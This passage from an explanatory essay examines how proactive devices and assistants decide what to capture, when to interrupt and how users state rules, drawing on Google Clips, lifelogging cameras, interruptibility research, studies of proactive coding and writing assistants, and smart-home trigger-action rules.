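Google then added bonuses for smiles, pets and faces, especially faces the camera had seen often. By May 2018 it had added hugs, kisses, jumping and dancing, which customers particularly wanted. The bonus for familiar faces was the main way in which Clips adapted to its owner. The camera could learn who mattered to its owner, but not, for example, that the owner liked shots of the back of a child's head. Owners' choices to keep or delete clips in a phone app would have been useful evidence of their tastes, but Popular Science's *Google’s Clips camera uses AI* reports that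 the system did not learn from them.

Scientific American's *The “Clips” Camera Just Might Be the Weirdest Product Ever* criticized Google's camera for waiting for happy faces and tending to skip people who were sad, angry or crying. Those moments may also be well worth recording, such as when a child drops an ice cream. Google planned to add a setting that would respond to changes of expression instead.

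A good score didn't guarantee a recording, because the battery had to last about three hours. Clips spent much of its time in a low-power mode, checking one frame a second. If a frame scored above a threshold, the camera switched to 15 frames a second and saved a clip at the first peak in quality. The threshold depended on how much the camera had recently shot. An assistant could similarly become less likely to interrupt after it has interrupted several times, though the purpose would be to avoid annoying the user rather than to save battery and avoid repetition.

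The first peak may not be the best one, and the camera can't predict whether a better one will follow. A child's first jump might score 0.7, and another 20 seconds later might score 0.9. Google dealt with this partly by recording more than it meant to show. Clips grouped similar-looking moments and limited how many it kept from each group. Before sending anything to the phone, it compared everything it had shot and transferred only the best and least repetitive recordings. This second selection couldn't recover moments that the camera hadn't kept in the first.

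### More keepers or fewer duds

Suppose an afternoon contains 20 moments worth keeping, and the owner can set the camera to a low or high capture rate.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Clips saved | 15 | 50 |
| Worth keeping | 12 | 18 |
| Not worth keeping | 3 | 32 |
| Good moments missed | 8 | 2 |
| Precision | 80% | 36% |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |

The high setting catches six more good moments and gives the owner 29 more clips to delete. By the expected-utility rule, the high setting is better if a good moment is worth more than about five times the bother of deleting a bad clip. Most parents would probably accept the extra deleting on a birthday, but they might not after a month of 50 clips a day.

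Clips had low, medium and high capture rates. Google Design's *Control and Simplicity in the Age of AI*, by the product's design lead, describes the high rate as heavily favoring recall, for people who didn't mind looking through a lot of material afterwards. Even before adding the high rate, the team had chosen to save more clips than most people would keep. The extra clips also gave owners a better idea of what the camera tended to record than a small, polished selection could have.

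Clips had a shutter button that let people record on command. The designers admitted that it compromised their aim of freeing parents from operating a camera, but owners worried less about missing something when they had it. On its help page, Google advised owners to use the button for any moment they definitely wanted, because Clips would get "more", but not "all". The advice was honest, but it required owners to watch for important moments themselves, which they had bought the camera to do for them.

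One early user set up the camera while he washed the dishes and got back a loop of himself scrubbing a pan. Google's designers concluded that he expected too much of an "intelligent" camera, and they added instructions about pointing it at children and pets. But the camera was also at fault, because one that detected salience better would have saved nothing. The designers had wanted it not to go too long without capturing something, which may be why it saved the clip. A rule like that guarantees false positives when nothing worth capturing happens.

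### What reviewers found, and how Clips ended

Engadget's *Google Clips review* (2018) found the camera unpredictable. The reviewer used the shutter button to teach it that a puppy named Hudson was important, then left it on a sofa near him for an hour. It saved about a dozen clips, mostly of his rear, and missed him sniffing at the lens. It also missed a burst of laughter among friends. The reviewer danced and hopped in front of the camera to find out what triggered it, but learned only that smiles and familiar faces helped.

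TechRadar's *Google Clips review* was harsher after nearly a month of use. The reviewer kept pressing the shutter button, still convinced they could pick the moments that mattered better than the camera could. The review called Clips "usually way more 'miss' than 'hit'".

Eadicicco (2018), in *Google's Tiny New Camera Uses AI to Become Your Personal Photographer*, was more favorable. Of 70 clips the camera took automatically in a home with two cats, only one showed an empty frame. This is the closest thing to a measurement in the reviews, but it doesn't give the share of clips Eadicicco wanted to keep, and nobody counted the good moments the camera missed. The reviewers also watched for misses more closely than an ordinary owner would, so their complaints may exaggerate how disappointing the camera was to use.

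In October 2019, 9to5Google's *RIP Google Clips, you weird little automatic camera* reported that Google had quietly removed the camera from its online store. Google ended software support on December 31, 2021 and withdrew the app from the app stores. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, but the camera was useless without it.

Google gave no reason in its notice, and without sales figures or a survey of owners there is no way to tell how much each fault contributed. The evidence that price mattered is fairly good. 9to5Google recalls that most reviewers thought $249 was too much, and Scientific American had predicted a flop partly because phones took better pictures. The camera's missed moments are also well documented, though only by a handful of reviewers. There is less evidence that people avoided the camera because they found it sinister. Star Tribune's *GOOGLE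 CLIPS $250* says that the idea made people "freak out", but its own complaint after two weeks was that the camera couldn't replace a phone.

The reviews also suggest that placement was a problem, one that better scoring would not have solved. Clips chose when to record, but its owner still had to choose where to put it, and it worked best three to eight feet from its subject. TechRadar's reviewer found that interesting things kept happening out of view. Eadicicco had trouble finding surfaces close enough to the cats and remembering to use the camera at all. Someone who can predict when and where the cats will do something funny could film it with a phone instead.

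### Recording first and choosing later

A device can also record nearly everything and leave the choice until afterwards. Hodges and colleagues considered this for SenseCam and rejected it because it would use too much power and memory. They also thought a continuously recording camera would worry people more than one that took a picture every 30 seconds or so. Storage has become much cheaper since 2006, which weakens their practical objection but doesn't make continuous recording less worrying.

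Memoto, a wearable camera from the early 2010s, left part of the choice until the end of the day. Tech.co's *The Memoto Lifelogging Camera* describes software that would use location, time, color, composition and faces to pick 30 key moments per day. The software still had to estimate salience, but it could use data from the whole day to do so.

Waiting longer helps more, since some moments matter only because of what happens later. Gemmell and colleagues wanted SenseCam to help people who had lost their glasses, or who had forgotten the name of an expensive French wine they drank three weeks earlier. No sensible estimate of salience would have picked out the glasses lying on a shelf. Once the owner asks where they are, the device is responding to a command and no longer has to predict what the owner wants. The owner can also search by whatever they remember. In one of the researchers' examples,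 someone can find a web page again only because they looked at it while on the phone with their estate agent.

There is some evidence that people are poor judges of which pictures will be useful later. Sellen, Fogg and colleagues (2007), in *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?*, had 19 students wear SenseCam for two days. It took an average of 643 pictures a day automatically, and the researchers asked the students to take at least 40 more themselves, as a visual journal. Among the ten students with complete results over four months, the automatic pictures brought back more additional memories than the students' own, although the researchers had expected the students' own pictures to be better reminders.

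That is a small group, and the students could not frame their pictures properly because SenseCam had no viewfinder. The researchers also used software to select pictures with faces or distinctive colors from both kinds, and it had far more automatic pictures to choose from. The experiment is therefore better evidence for recording widely and then selecting than for recording alone.

People may not know in advance what they want a record for, either. *Consumer Usage of a Digital Memory Device Prototype* (Chapman, Love and colleagues, 2010) describes a study that lent SenseCam to 25 people in the United States, Japan and South Korea for about a week. The uses they found for it differed substantially from those they had expected. The designers of a camera like Clips have to decide beforehand what it should save, which is difficult when an archive can serve a purpose nobody had thought of.

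The disadvantage of taking pictures at fixed intervals is that somebody has to find the good ones later. A picture every 30 seconds for 12 hours makes 1,440 pictures. Suppose that 20 are worth keeping, and that software finds 18 of them but also wrongly selects 5% of the others. The owner gets 18 good pictures and 71 bad ones, a precision of only about 20%, because good pictures are so rare. Selecting later lets the owner try a different search, which is impossible if the camera never recorded the moment, but it doesn't by itself make the software more accurate.

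Windows Recall applies this approach to a computer screen. Microsoft announced it in 2024, postponed it after criticism of its security and privacy, and released it in April 2025 on PCs built to run AI software. If the user turns it on, it saves a snapshot every few seconds while the screen is changing, so they can later search for something they remember seeing. Microsoft included a filter to exclude snapshots containing passwords, card numbers and similar information.

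The filter again requires a choice at the moment of capture, but it has to estimate what the user would not want to keep. Its mistakes are also harder to notice than those of Clips. An owner of Clips saw each dull clip and deleted it, but hardly anyone will look through thousands of screen snapshots, so a password that gets past the filter may stay there until a thief finds it. Suppose that saving a password is 99 times as bad as losing a harmless snapshot. Under the expected-utility rule, the filter should then discard any snapshot with more than a 1% chance of containing a password. A filter that cautious would probably leave gaps in the record, which the user might discover only when a search failed.

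Amazon's Bee, a $75 wearable relaunched in October 2026, records its wearer's conversations, summarises them and suggests things to do next. Siegler (2026), in *Bee Here Now*, was astonished by how well it worked. Bee identified members of Siegler's family and what they wanted, even though they hadn't recorded voice samples. When a hotel charged Siegler for an unordered drink, Bee's summary of the conversation with the bartender supported Siegler's account. This is the experience of one enthusiastic owner, who guessed that the summaries were "maybe not 100% accurate" and didn't count the errors.

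The bar bill became important only when a dispute arose, after Bee had chosen what to put in the summary. Bee can also keep recordings, but someone who has only the summaries can't recover a detail the software left out, just as a Clips user can't recover a moment the camera didn't record. Bee doesn't have to choose which conversations to hear, but it still acts unprompted when it makes suggestions, which are based on a guess about what the wearer wants. It also hears everyone the wearer talks to, whether or not they agreed to it.

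A camera could avoid both the guessing and the permanent archive by holding only the last minute of video and saving it when its owner presses a button. The Engadget review begins with a puppy that hugged the reviewer's leg and wandered off before the reviewer could get a phone out. Someone wearing a camera with this button could have pressed it after the hug, already knowing they wanted to keep the moment. The camera wouldn't help find the lost glasses, because their owner wouldn't think to press the button when putting them down.

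## Timing: when an interruption is welcome

A person can want what a device offers but not want it at that moment. Suppose a dentist's office moves a patient's appointment from Thursday to Friday while she is in a job interview. She wants to know, but not during the interview. Half an hour later, at a bus stop with nothing else to do, she would be glad to hear it. Almost any message would be easy to take in there, but she still wouldn't want to hear about a sale on garden furniture.

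A device that offers things people don't want should make fewer offers, while one that offers wanted things at bad moments should make the same offers later. If the patient swipes the message away during her interview, that doesn't show which mistake the device made, and a device that concludes she doesn't care about appointments will do worse next time.

*Interruption cost* is the attention or time that an approach at a given moment takes from a person, or the annoyance it causes. *Interruptibility* is how open the person is to an approach at that moment, so it is high when interruption cost is low. LookOut made a small allowance for this by waiting until its user had probably finished reading, but it ignored whether a colleague had just walked in. A good message can fail because it comes at the wrong time. *MemoProAgent* (2026) tests reminders based on video from a wearer's point of view.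 A leading model scored 96% when it had both the relevant memory and the right moment, and 38% without the right moment.

### Putting a price on a moment

In 2003, Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, described a way to calculate interruption cost in dollars. Users said how much they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption in each of several states, such as working alone with high focus, talking in the office or driving. Software then estimated how likely each state was from typing, switching between programs, the calendar, nearby conversation and whether the user was looking at the screen. Writing D for the interruption, A for a state of attention and E for the evidence:

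Expected cost of D = the sum, over all states A, of p(A|E) × the cost of D in state A

Here is an invented example with three states.

| State | Probability | Cost of a phone call | Cost of a silent pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep in work | 50% | $4.00 | $0.50 |
| Lightly occupied | 30% | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Free | 20% | $0.20 | $0.00 |
| Expected cost | | $2.34 | $0.28 |

If the news is worth $2 to the user, a phone call now would leave her 34 cents worse off, and a pop-up that she reads would leave her $1.72 better off. If a call is the only option, a device that chooses between acting now and doing nothing would not call. But if a call in ten minutes would cost her only 40 cents, and the news would still be worth $1.50, waiting gains her $1.10. The device therefore needs to forecast these amounts as well as estimate their current values. Horvitz and Apacible's software predicted how long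 it would be until the cost of interruption became low, and how long until it became low for at least five minutes.

To train the software, the researchers filmed people at work and had them watch the film afterwards and rate the disruption an interruption would have caused as low, medium or high. One person's five hours of film gave 9,384 two-second slices, but the rating changed only 202 times, or about once every minute and a half. The researchers tested the model on a random 15% of the slices, so nearly every test slice came from within a few seconds of training slices, usually with the same rating. Even a very high score would therefore be weak evidence of how well the model would do the following week.

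The dollar figures are hypothetical too, since hardly anyone has ever paid to avoid a pop-up. And people calmly watching films of themselves may judge an interruption more kindly than they would have at the time. *BusyBody*, by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, describes a later Microsoft system that asked people at intervals during their work how interruptible they were. This gets fresher answers, but the system has to interrupt people to collect them.

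### Sensors against human judges

In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005), Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues compared a statistical model with people. They recorded 602 hours of sound and video in the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, a computer asked the occupant to "rate your current interruptibility" from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning "Highly Non-interruptible". The occupants were present for 672 of these requests, and 32% of the ratings were 5.

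The researchers went through the recordings and noted by hand what simple sensors could have detected, such as whether the occupant was talking, typing, on the phone or with a guest. A model using these notes distinguished the 5s from the other ratings with 82.4% accuracy. Forty people who watched recordings of the same offices were 76.9% accurate, and always answering "not a 5" would have been 68% accurate.

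The judges didn't know the people they were watching, so a colleague might have done better. The hand-made notes were also probably more accurate than real sensors would have been, but this turned out not to matter much. According to Microsoft's *Constructing and Evaluating Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, the abstract of a talk by Fogarty, an ordinary laptop with no extra sensors also beat human observers at spotting the worst moments to interrupt.

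The researchers assigned a quarter of the 5s themselves, for the 54 cases in which the occupant heard the request but didn't answer within 30 seconds, usually because of a phone call or a guest. This was sensible, but it means that the model was partly predicting who was in conversation, and someone silently absorbed in a budget is harder to detect. In *Examining Task Engagement in Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, Fogarty, Ko and colleagues noted that earlier work had mostly reported on social engagement, and went on to study engagement in tasks.

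The four administrators had similar jobs but gave very different ratings. One chose 1, the most interruptible, for 31.5% of the requests, and another for only 6.6%. A model trained on the first person would probably interrupt the second too often. The question also didn't specify who would be interrupting or why. Someone who answers 5 may still want to hear at once that her child's school has called, so the rating helps to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be, but not how useful.

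An office worker's computer and calendar reveal a lot about what they are doing, but a smart speaker in a living room has less information. It could probably detect a conversation from the sound, but it couldn't distinguish someone reading silently from an empty room by sound alone.

### Breaks between subtasks

A device can wait for a *breakpoint* instead of estimating how busy someone is. A breakpoint is a boundary between one task or subtask and the next, such as sending an email or closing a file. People have less to hold in mind at these points, so they should lose less when interrupted. Some news can't wait for a breakpoint, so the device also needs a maximum delay.

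*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people found interruptions less disruptive at task boundaries. The study tried these breakpoints and other triggers in programming. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs with three versions of an assistant. The basic version only answered requests. The "ghost" version could also send messages and change the code unprompted. The full version added a visible cursor for the assistant and the ability to attach conversations to particular lines of code.

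Three of the six triggers were breakpoints: finishing a block of code, running the program and pasting in several lines. The others were writing a comment, keeping some code selected for 15 seconds and doing nothing for 30 seconds. The students made use of 53% of the assistant's 398 unprompted actions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive, meaning they turned to look, found nothing helpful and dismissed or reversed what the assistant had done.

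Students engaged with 73% of the messages that came after a paste and 67% of those that came after a run. But they ignored about half of those that came after a finished block, even though this is as clear a breakpoint as the others. Many of these messages only acknowledged that the student had finished the block and asked if they needed more help, and people won't welcome a message that says nothing useful, even if it is well timed.

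The assistant can also tell from a crash what sort of help the student needs, which may be part of why interrupting at breakpoints works. Debugging accounted for 26% of all interactions with the assistant but only 7% of the disruptions, whereas a third of the disruptions came while students were writing code they had already planned. Comments were a more ambiguous cue. Students took up 69% of the assistant's approaches after a comment, but some wrote comments as notes to themselves and didn't expect an answer.

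When the assistant could act unprompted, the students needed less time to make sense of each of its contributions, about 19 seconds instead of 35, but they took about 17 minutes per program whichever version they had. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.6 for the basic version, 4.6 for the ghost and 3.8 for the full version. With so few students, the difference between the ghost and the full version could be due to chance.

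Some students felt they could still steer the work, but one described "fighting against the AI", and another said "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt". The assistant ran on GPT-4, which was released in 2023 and is far weaker than current models. With a current model, more of the suggestions would be correct. That would reduce the disruptions caused by bad advice, but it might increase the loss of ownership, since the student would have less left to do.

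### When someone stops typing

Pauses are easy to detect, but someone who has stopped work may not have attention to spare. Pu and colleagues included the 30-second trigger as a sign of low mental workload. The students, however, said that when they did nothing for a long time, they were usually working out a design or a problem in their heads. They preferred to try to solve it first and then ask for help themselves.

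Timing is even harder in writing, because much of the work happens while nothing appears on the screen. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor for a week. Each participant set up "partners" with a role, such as finding evidence, and a condition for stepping in, such as a claim with no support. A partner could respond to a pause (five seconds by default), the end of a sentence, or text that the writer kept selected. A language model then read the draft and the last 15 seconds of keystrokes and decided whether any partner's condition applied. If so, a small tag appeared in the side panel and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it.

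| Trigger | Offers | Ignored | Opened for ideas | Asked to change the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

Writers ignored offers made after a pause more often than any other kind. They were much keener on offers about text they had selected, but selecting a passage and waiting is already close to asking for help. The designers still had reason to keep the pause trigger. Without it, the share of offers that writers opened would have risen from 42% to 51%, but just over half of all the offers they opened would have disappeared. One participant recalled thinking, when no partner appeared, "That was a good time for one to like pop in."

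A pause is weak evidence that an interruption is welcome. Suppose a novelist stops in the middle of a sentence. If she is stuck, a suggestion will help. If she is holding a line of dialogue in her head, a suggestion may make her lose it, which she considers twice as bad as the help is good. Under the expected-utility rule, the assistant should speak only if the chance that she is stuck is more than two-thirds. If she is stuck in 40% of such pauses, it should keep quiet. Waiting another 20 seconds may not reveal whether she is stuck, because hard thinking takes a long time too.

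What she did before the pause may be more useful. Suppose she rewrites the same sentence three times before half of the pauses in which she is stuck, but before only a tenth of those in which she is thinking. If she has just done this, the chance that she is stuck rises to 77%, and the assistant should speak. Zhang and colleagues' language model had this sort of evidence, and writers still ignored nearly two-thirds of its offers after pauses. Some of those writers may have been stuck but not wanted that particular help, though the figures can't show whether this happened.

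The assistant can also make a wrong guess less harmful by making its offer easy to dismiss. The participants liked the tags because they could dismiss one by continuing to type. But Fogarty and colleagues cite experiments in which instant-message notifications disrupted people's work even when they ignored them. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their editor with one that made no offers, so nobody knows how many lines of dialogue the tags kept people from writing.

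An assistant that never interrupts a pause and waits to be asked would suit the programmers who wanted to try for themselves first. But it wouldn't help people like the writer who said of ordinary chatbots, "I don't even know what question to ask".

### Fewer offers or better moments

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) got much better results by timing suggestions to pauses. Their 65 participants, all students, spent 20 minutes programming with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions unprompted. It made a suggestion after five seconds without activity, if at least 20 seconds had passed since its last one. It also responded at once when the student's program produced an error. Suggestions appeared in the chat panel as one-line summaries that the student could open.

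Three groups of students used different versions of this assistant, and each version raised the share of tests that their programs passed, by between 12% and 18%. In one group, 90% preferred it to the ordinary assistant. In another, whose version could also show its changes in the code before the student accepted them, 80% did. The third group had a more persistent version, which waited five seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and showed five at a time instead of three. Only 47% of that group preferred it, and students called it "distracting" and "annoying".

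People disliked the persistent version, although performance measures alone would have shown nothing wrong with it. Besides having a shorter wait, it made more suggestions at once than the other versions and lacked some of the instructions that guided what to suggest. The results therefore don't show how much of the dislike was due to timing.

The contrast with Pu and colleagues' programmers is smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues compared whole assistants, so the suggestions after errors may have produced most of the benefit and those after pauses very little. Their unprompted assistant could also see the student's code, which their ordinary one couldn't. One student gave this as the reason for preferring it, and an assistant that could see the code but waited for questions might have done as well. Chen and colleagues also counted tests passed in a fixed time, while Pu and colleagues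 measured how long students took. Nearly all of the students in Pu and colleagues' study finished, which left less room for a difference to appear.

The form of the offers probably matters too. A one-line summary in a side panel is easier to ignore than an assistant that edits code while its user is thinking. Chen and colleagues didn't report a measure of control, but students in their study asked for a way to turn suggestions off or change how often they appeared.

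Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMemAssist*, tried to estimate directly what people had in mind. Their smart glasses used a camera and microphones to keep a running list of up to seven things the wearer had recently seen or heard. An item's recency score fell to zero after 30 seconds unless something renewed it. When a language model proposed a message, the software scored it like this:

Utility = importance and relevance − (displacement + interference)

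Displacement is the value of whatever the message would push out of the wearer's memory. Interference is higher when a spoken message competes with unrelated speech the wearer is still holding in mind. The glasses system delivered messages that scored above 0.75, held those between 0 and 0.75 to score again later, and discarded the rest. In the researchers' example, the wearer has put a bottle of wine near the edge of a table when a friend asks how many eggs are left. The system holds its warning about the bottle until the wearer has counted the eggs, though the bottle could fall in the meantime.

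Twelve engineers and scientists set tables, packed bags and tidied desks while an experimenter made relevant and irrelevant remarks. In half of the tasks, they used a comparison system in which a language model, instructed to avoid needless interruptions, decided when to speak.

| | Memory model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered at once | 130 | 332 |
| Messages that got a positive response | 32 | 31 |
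| Share | 24.6% | 9.3% |

The memory model produced the same number of welcome messages with 202 fewer interruptions. This is an improvement, but it may have little to do with timing, because the software discarded 57 messages and held back only 31 for later. Deleting messages at random would also have made the glasses interrupt less, though it would have lost welcome messages too. A trial that randomises the timing of the same messages could separate the effect of timing from the effect of discarding messages.

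Participants reported less frustration with the memory model (2.3 out of 7, against 3.1). This was the only significant difference among ten survey questions, and if the questions were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such difference about 40% of the time. Their ratings of timing and interruption didn't differ significantly, nor did the time they took. The share of messages that participants welcomed is better evidence, though it comes from only 12 people, all used to wearable devices.

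Timing seemed to have little effect on whether participants felt in control. Five felt in control because they could ignore the voice and carry on, while the five who didn't mostly said they couldn't tell the system to talk less or about something else. The writers, who had chosen their partners' roles and conditions and could let a tag fade, were more comfortable. One said that being asked questions instead of given instructions made her feel she had "everything under control". The comparison is loose because the people and tasks differed, but it fits the complaints of the programmers whose assistant changed their code.

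The researchers chose the importance weights and the 0.75 threshold through testing, and the wearers couldn't change them. Some wearers wanted specific changes. One said, "I always forget my keys, tell me that automatically."

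## Preferences written down as rules

The wearer who wanted to hear about forgotten keys was stating a rule: if I leave without my keys, tell me. A full trigger-action rule has three parts. The *event* triggers the rule, such as the front door opening from the inside. The *condition* must also be true at that moment, such as the keys still hanging on their hook. The *action* is what the device then does, such as playing a reminder. LookOut's users could adjust how sure the program had to be before it acted, while a rule lets people choose the occasions. But a rule doesn't specify how much each occasion matters, so the device gives the same reminder to someone walking to the mailbox and someone leaving for two weeks.

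The best-known system for writing such rules is IFTTT, short for "if this, then that", a web service that connects apps and household devices. Huang and Cakmak (2015) reported in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* that systems of this kind had millions of users.

In *Practical Trigger-Action Programming in the Smart Home* (2014), Ur, McManus and colleagues examined whether ordinary people could use trigger-action rules. They asked people online what they would want a smart home to do, and found that such rules could express most of the answers. They also found great variety in 67,169 rules that people had shared on IFTTT. In a usability test with 226 participants, inexperienced users quickly learned to make rules with several triggers or actions.

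This is good evidence that people can learn the format. It is weaker evidence that the rules will serve them well at home, because a usability test ends when the participant has built the rule, before it has run in daily life.

Ur and colleagues also found that some of the triggers people wanted would require machine learning. For example, to follow "if I'm tired, dim the lights", a device has to estimate tiredness and needs a threshold for it.

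### Raining, or starting to rain

A household might have the rule "if it rains, close the skylight". Rain starts and the skylight closes. Half an hour later, with the rain still falling, the owner burns some toast and opens the skylight to let the smoke out. If the system treats rain as an event, something that happens at an instant, the rule has already run and the skylight stays open until the next shower, even if the owner forgets about it and goes out. If the system treats rain as a state, something that lasts, the rule still applies and the skylight closes again while the owner is trying to clear the smoke.

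Adding a condition makes the problem worse. Suppose the rule is "if it rains and nobody is home, close the skylight". Rain starts at two while the owner is home, the owner leaves at three, and the rain stops at five.

| How the system reads the rule | When the skylight closes |
|---|---|
| Rain starts while nobody is home | Never, because the owner was home at two |
| The last person leaves while it is raining | At three |
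| Rain starts at the instant the last person leaves | Never, barring a freak coincidence |
| It is raining and nobody is home | At three, and again if anything opens it before five |

Two of these readings leave a wet floor, and nothing in the owner's sentence rules them out.

Actions have a similar problem. Huang and Cakmak distinguish instantaneous actions, such as sending a message, from extended ones, such as brewing coffee, and sustained ones, such as keeping a lamp on. Someone who asks for a lamp to be on "if it's dark" may expect it to go off at dawn, but a simple if-then system leaves it on until another rule or a person turns it off.

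Huang and Cakmak ran two user studies on these distinctions. People interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules for a behavior the researchers asked for. This is consistent with Ur and colleagues' finding that participants learned to assemble rules quickly, because a person can assemble a rule easily and still be wrong about what it will do.

Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, studied the same gap by giving people finished rules to read. They identified ten classes of bug, which concerned control flow, timing and users' mistaken expectations. Two rules that keep triggering each other, for example, would be a control-flow bug. They assigned each of 153 participants to one way of treating events and states, and showed them a series of rules, half of which contained a bug. Most of the ten classes of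 bug made it harder for participants to predict what a rule would do.

So people are worse at predicting what a rule will do when the rule is faulty, which is when they most need to. The study took place online, and someone living with a faulty rule would get more clues than a participant reading one on a screen. They would easily notice a lamp that flashes all evening, but a skylight that stays open only in one particular sequence of weather and errands could go unnoticed for a year.

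### Do rules keep the user in control?

Shneiderman argued in 1997 that people need to be able to predict what a system will do. Explicit rules look like a way of giving them that while still letting the device act by itself. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. People know in advance on which occasions they want the device to act.
2. They can write those occasions down in a form the device can follow.
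3. They can tell from a rule what the device will do.
4. If they dislike the result, they can find the rule responsible and change it.
5. Someone who can predict and change what a device does is in control of it.

Ur and colleagues' results support the claim that people can write rules, but the other two studies cast doubt on the claim that people can predict what those rules will do, at least when a rule has more than one trigger. Even so, an owner who predicted wrongly can go back and read the rule, while the owner of a learning thermostat that turned the heat down has no rule to read. The argument may therefore be stronger if it claims only that rules give people more control than a device's guesses do, even if they give less than people expect.

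Being able to predict a device, and even to change its rules, also doesn't guarantee control over it at a given moment. The owner with the burnt toast wrote the skylight rule, understands it perfectly and can delete it. But deleting it means finding a phone in a smoky kitchen, and until then the owner is struggling against the motor. A device that follows rules therefore needs an easy way to override them.

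People may not know in advance what they want, either. In *Programmable Smart Home Toolkits Should Better Address Households’ Social Needs*, Salovaara, Bellucci and colleagues (2021) studied families who had a programmable toolkit at home for six weeks. Even with extensive help from the researchers, the families struggled to identify anything they needed to automate, apart from social needs, which came up in every family. This counts against the first claim in the argument, because people who can't think of a use for a rule even with a researcher's help are unlikely to foresee the odd cases in which it will go wrong.

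People don't have to foresee everything to rely on rules, because they can write a rule after the first annoyance and have it ready for the second. This works fairly well for things that happen every week, such as a hall light that wakes the baby, but it helps little with a pipe that bursts once in 15 years. A device that learns from its owner's behavior won't have seen a burst pipe either, so rare events aren't a reason to prefer learning.

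Rules can also conflict with one another. Suppose the skylight's owner adds "if the kitchen is smoky, open the skylight". Each rule is sensible alone, but if the kitchen is smoky while it is raining, a system that treats both conditions as states would have to open and close the skylight at once. Ten rules make 45 pairs that might conflict, and 30 rules make 435, so few people will check every pair when they add a rule.

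Software can take over some of this work. Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello (2019), in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, observe that mistakes in composing rules can make devices behave unpredictably, and set out to help non-programmers debug them. Nandi and Ernst (2016), in *Automatic trigger generation for rule-based smart homes*, deal with rules that have too few triggers. In one of their examples, a rule extends window awnings when the temperature passes a threshold. Suppose the owner wants this only in sunshine. If the temperature passes the threshold under cloud and the sun comes out an hour later, a rule triggered only by the temperature will not extend the awnings. Their technique analyses a rule's actions to work out which triggers it needs.

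Automated checkers can fairly easily find rules that send contradictory commands to the same device, such as a skylight. They have more trouble with rules that interact through the physical world. If one rule opens a window when the air is stale and another turns up the heating when the room is cold, no device gets contradictory commands, but in winter the heat escapes through the open window. To catch this, the checker's model of the house must include the fact that open windows let in cold air. No checker can detect when a rule works exactly as written but isn't what the owner meant.

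### When to hold back

People tend to write rules about when a device should act and forget to say when it shouldn't. *iThem* (Wang, Manesh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule that turns a light blue when it rains, which shouldn't run when the user is away or asleep. The exceptions are much harder to list than the trigger, since the owner might be watching a film, putting a child to bed or showing the house to a buyer.

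Adding conditions to the rule works well for a few common exceptions. Suppose it starts raining 100 times a year, and the owner wants the light to turn blue only on the 40 occasions when they are home and awake. The plain rule turns the light blue all 100 times, so its precision is 40% and its recall is 100%. If the owner adds "only if I'm home and awake", and the sensors detect this correctly 90% of the time, the light turns blue on 36 of the 40 wanted occasions and 6 of the 60 unwanted ones. Precision rises to 86%, but recall falls to 90%.

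That trade-off is good for a mood light but would be terrible for a leak alarm, because each exception adds another way for the alarm to stay silent by mistake.

A single setting can do some of what a list of rules does. The capture rate on Google Clips let owners ask for fewer clips overall, without describing the ones they didn't want. A general "quiet" mode does something similar for a whole house. Such settings are easy to use but very imprecise, since the owner can't use them to turn off the mood light and keep the leak alarm.

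### Rules in ordinary language

Menus can only offer triggers and actions that a designer has thought of. Language models let people state a rule, or just a goal, in their own words. An early example for the home is *Sasha* (2024), in which King, Yu and colleagues used language models to respond to requests such as "make it cozy" and "help me sleep better" by adjusting devices at once or creating automation routines. They found that the models of the time could find creative ways to meet difficult goals but failed in recurring ways that made them less useful.

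Companies have since put the idea into products. Google's Gemini for Home and Amazon's Alexa+, which both began to reach customers in 2025, let people describe a routine in words instead of assembling it from menus. Models have also improved a lot since the Sasha experiments, so a current one should make far fewer mistakes like relying on a lamp the house doesn't have. But it still can't infer from the word "cozy" whether a particular person likes a room at 19 degrees or 23.

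People who write rules in their own words can include conditions that no menu lists, such as "if the kids seem to be arguing about the television". They can add exceptions as they state the rule. They can also describe a problem without knowing which sensor measures what.

Spoken rules bring back some of the ambiguity that a good menu would have removed. A menu can list "it starts raining" and "it is raining" as separate choices. In speech, most people won't make the distinction, and their words may not reveal it. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* reports a study of 85 non-programmers, who tended to prefer "when" for events and "while" for states. Yet "when" may not have helped them tell events from states any better than "if" did. An owner who says "when it's raining, close the skylight" could mean either, and may not have considered that there was a choice.

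How much this matters depends on when the software interprets the words. It can translate them once, when the owner writes them, into a trigger-action rule that the owner can read and correct. The skylight will then behave the same way whenever it rains, even when the owner would want something else. Or the software can keep the sentence and have a language model interpret it each time. The model can then make sensible exceptions for burnt toast, but it must again guess what the owner wants, and the owner can't be sure it will interpret the sentence the same way each time.

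ChatGPT's scheduled tasks combine an exact trigger with a condition that needs interpretation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), users on certain paid plans have been able since August to have a task respond to a new Gmail message, a message in a Slack channel or a change to proposed code on GitHub. One of the company's examples is summarizing an email that announces that registration has opened. The arrival of an email is easy to detect, but ChatGPT has to interpret whether the email makes that announcement. One that says "early-bird places go to members from Friday" might or might not count, and the user probably never considered that case.

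Users can also share these tasks, and recipients can change the instructions before running their own copy. They would be wise to do so, because a colleague's instruction to "draft a reply if a client sounds unhappy" doesn't include the colleague's idea of what an unhappy client sounds like.

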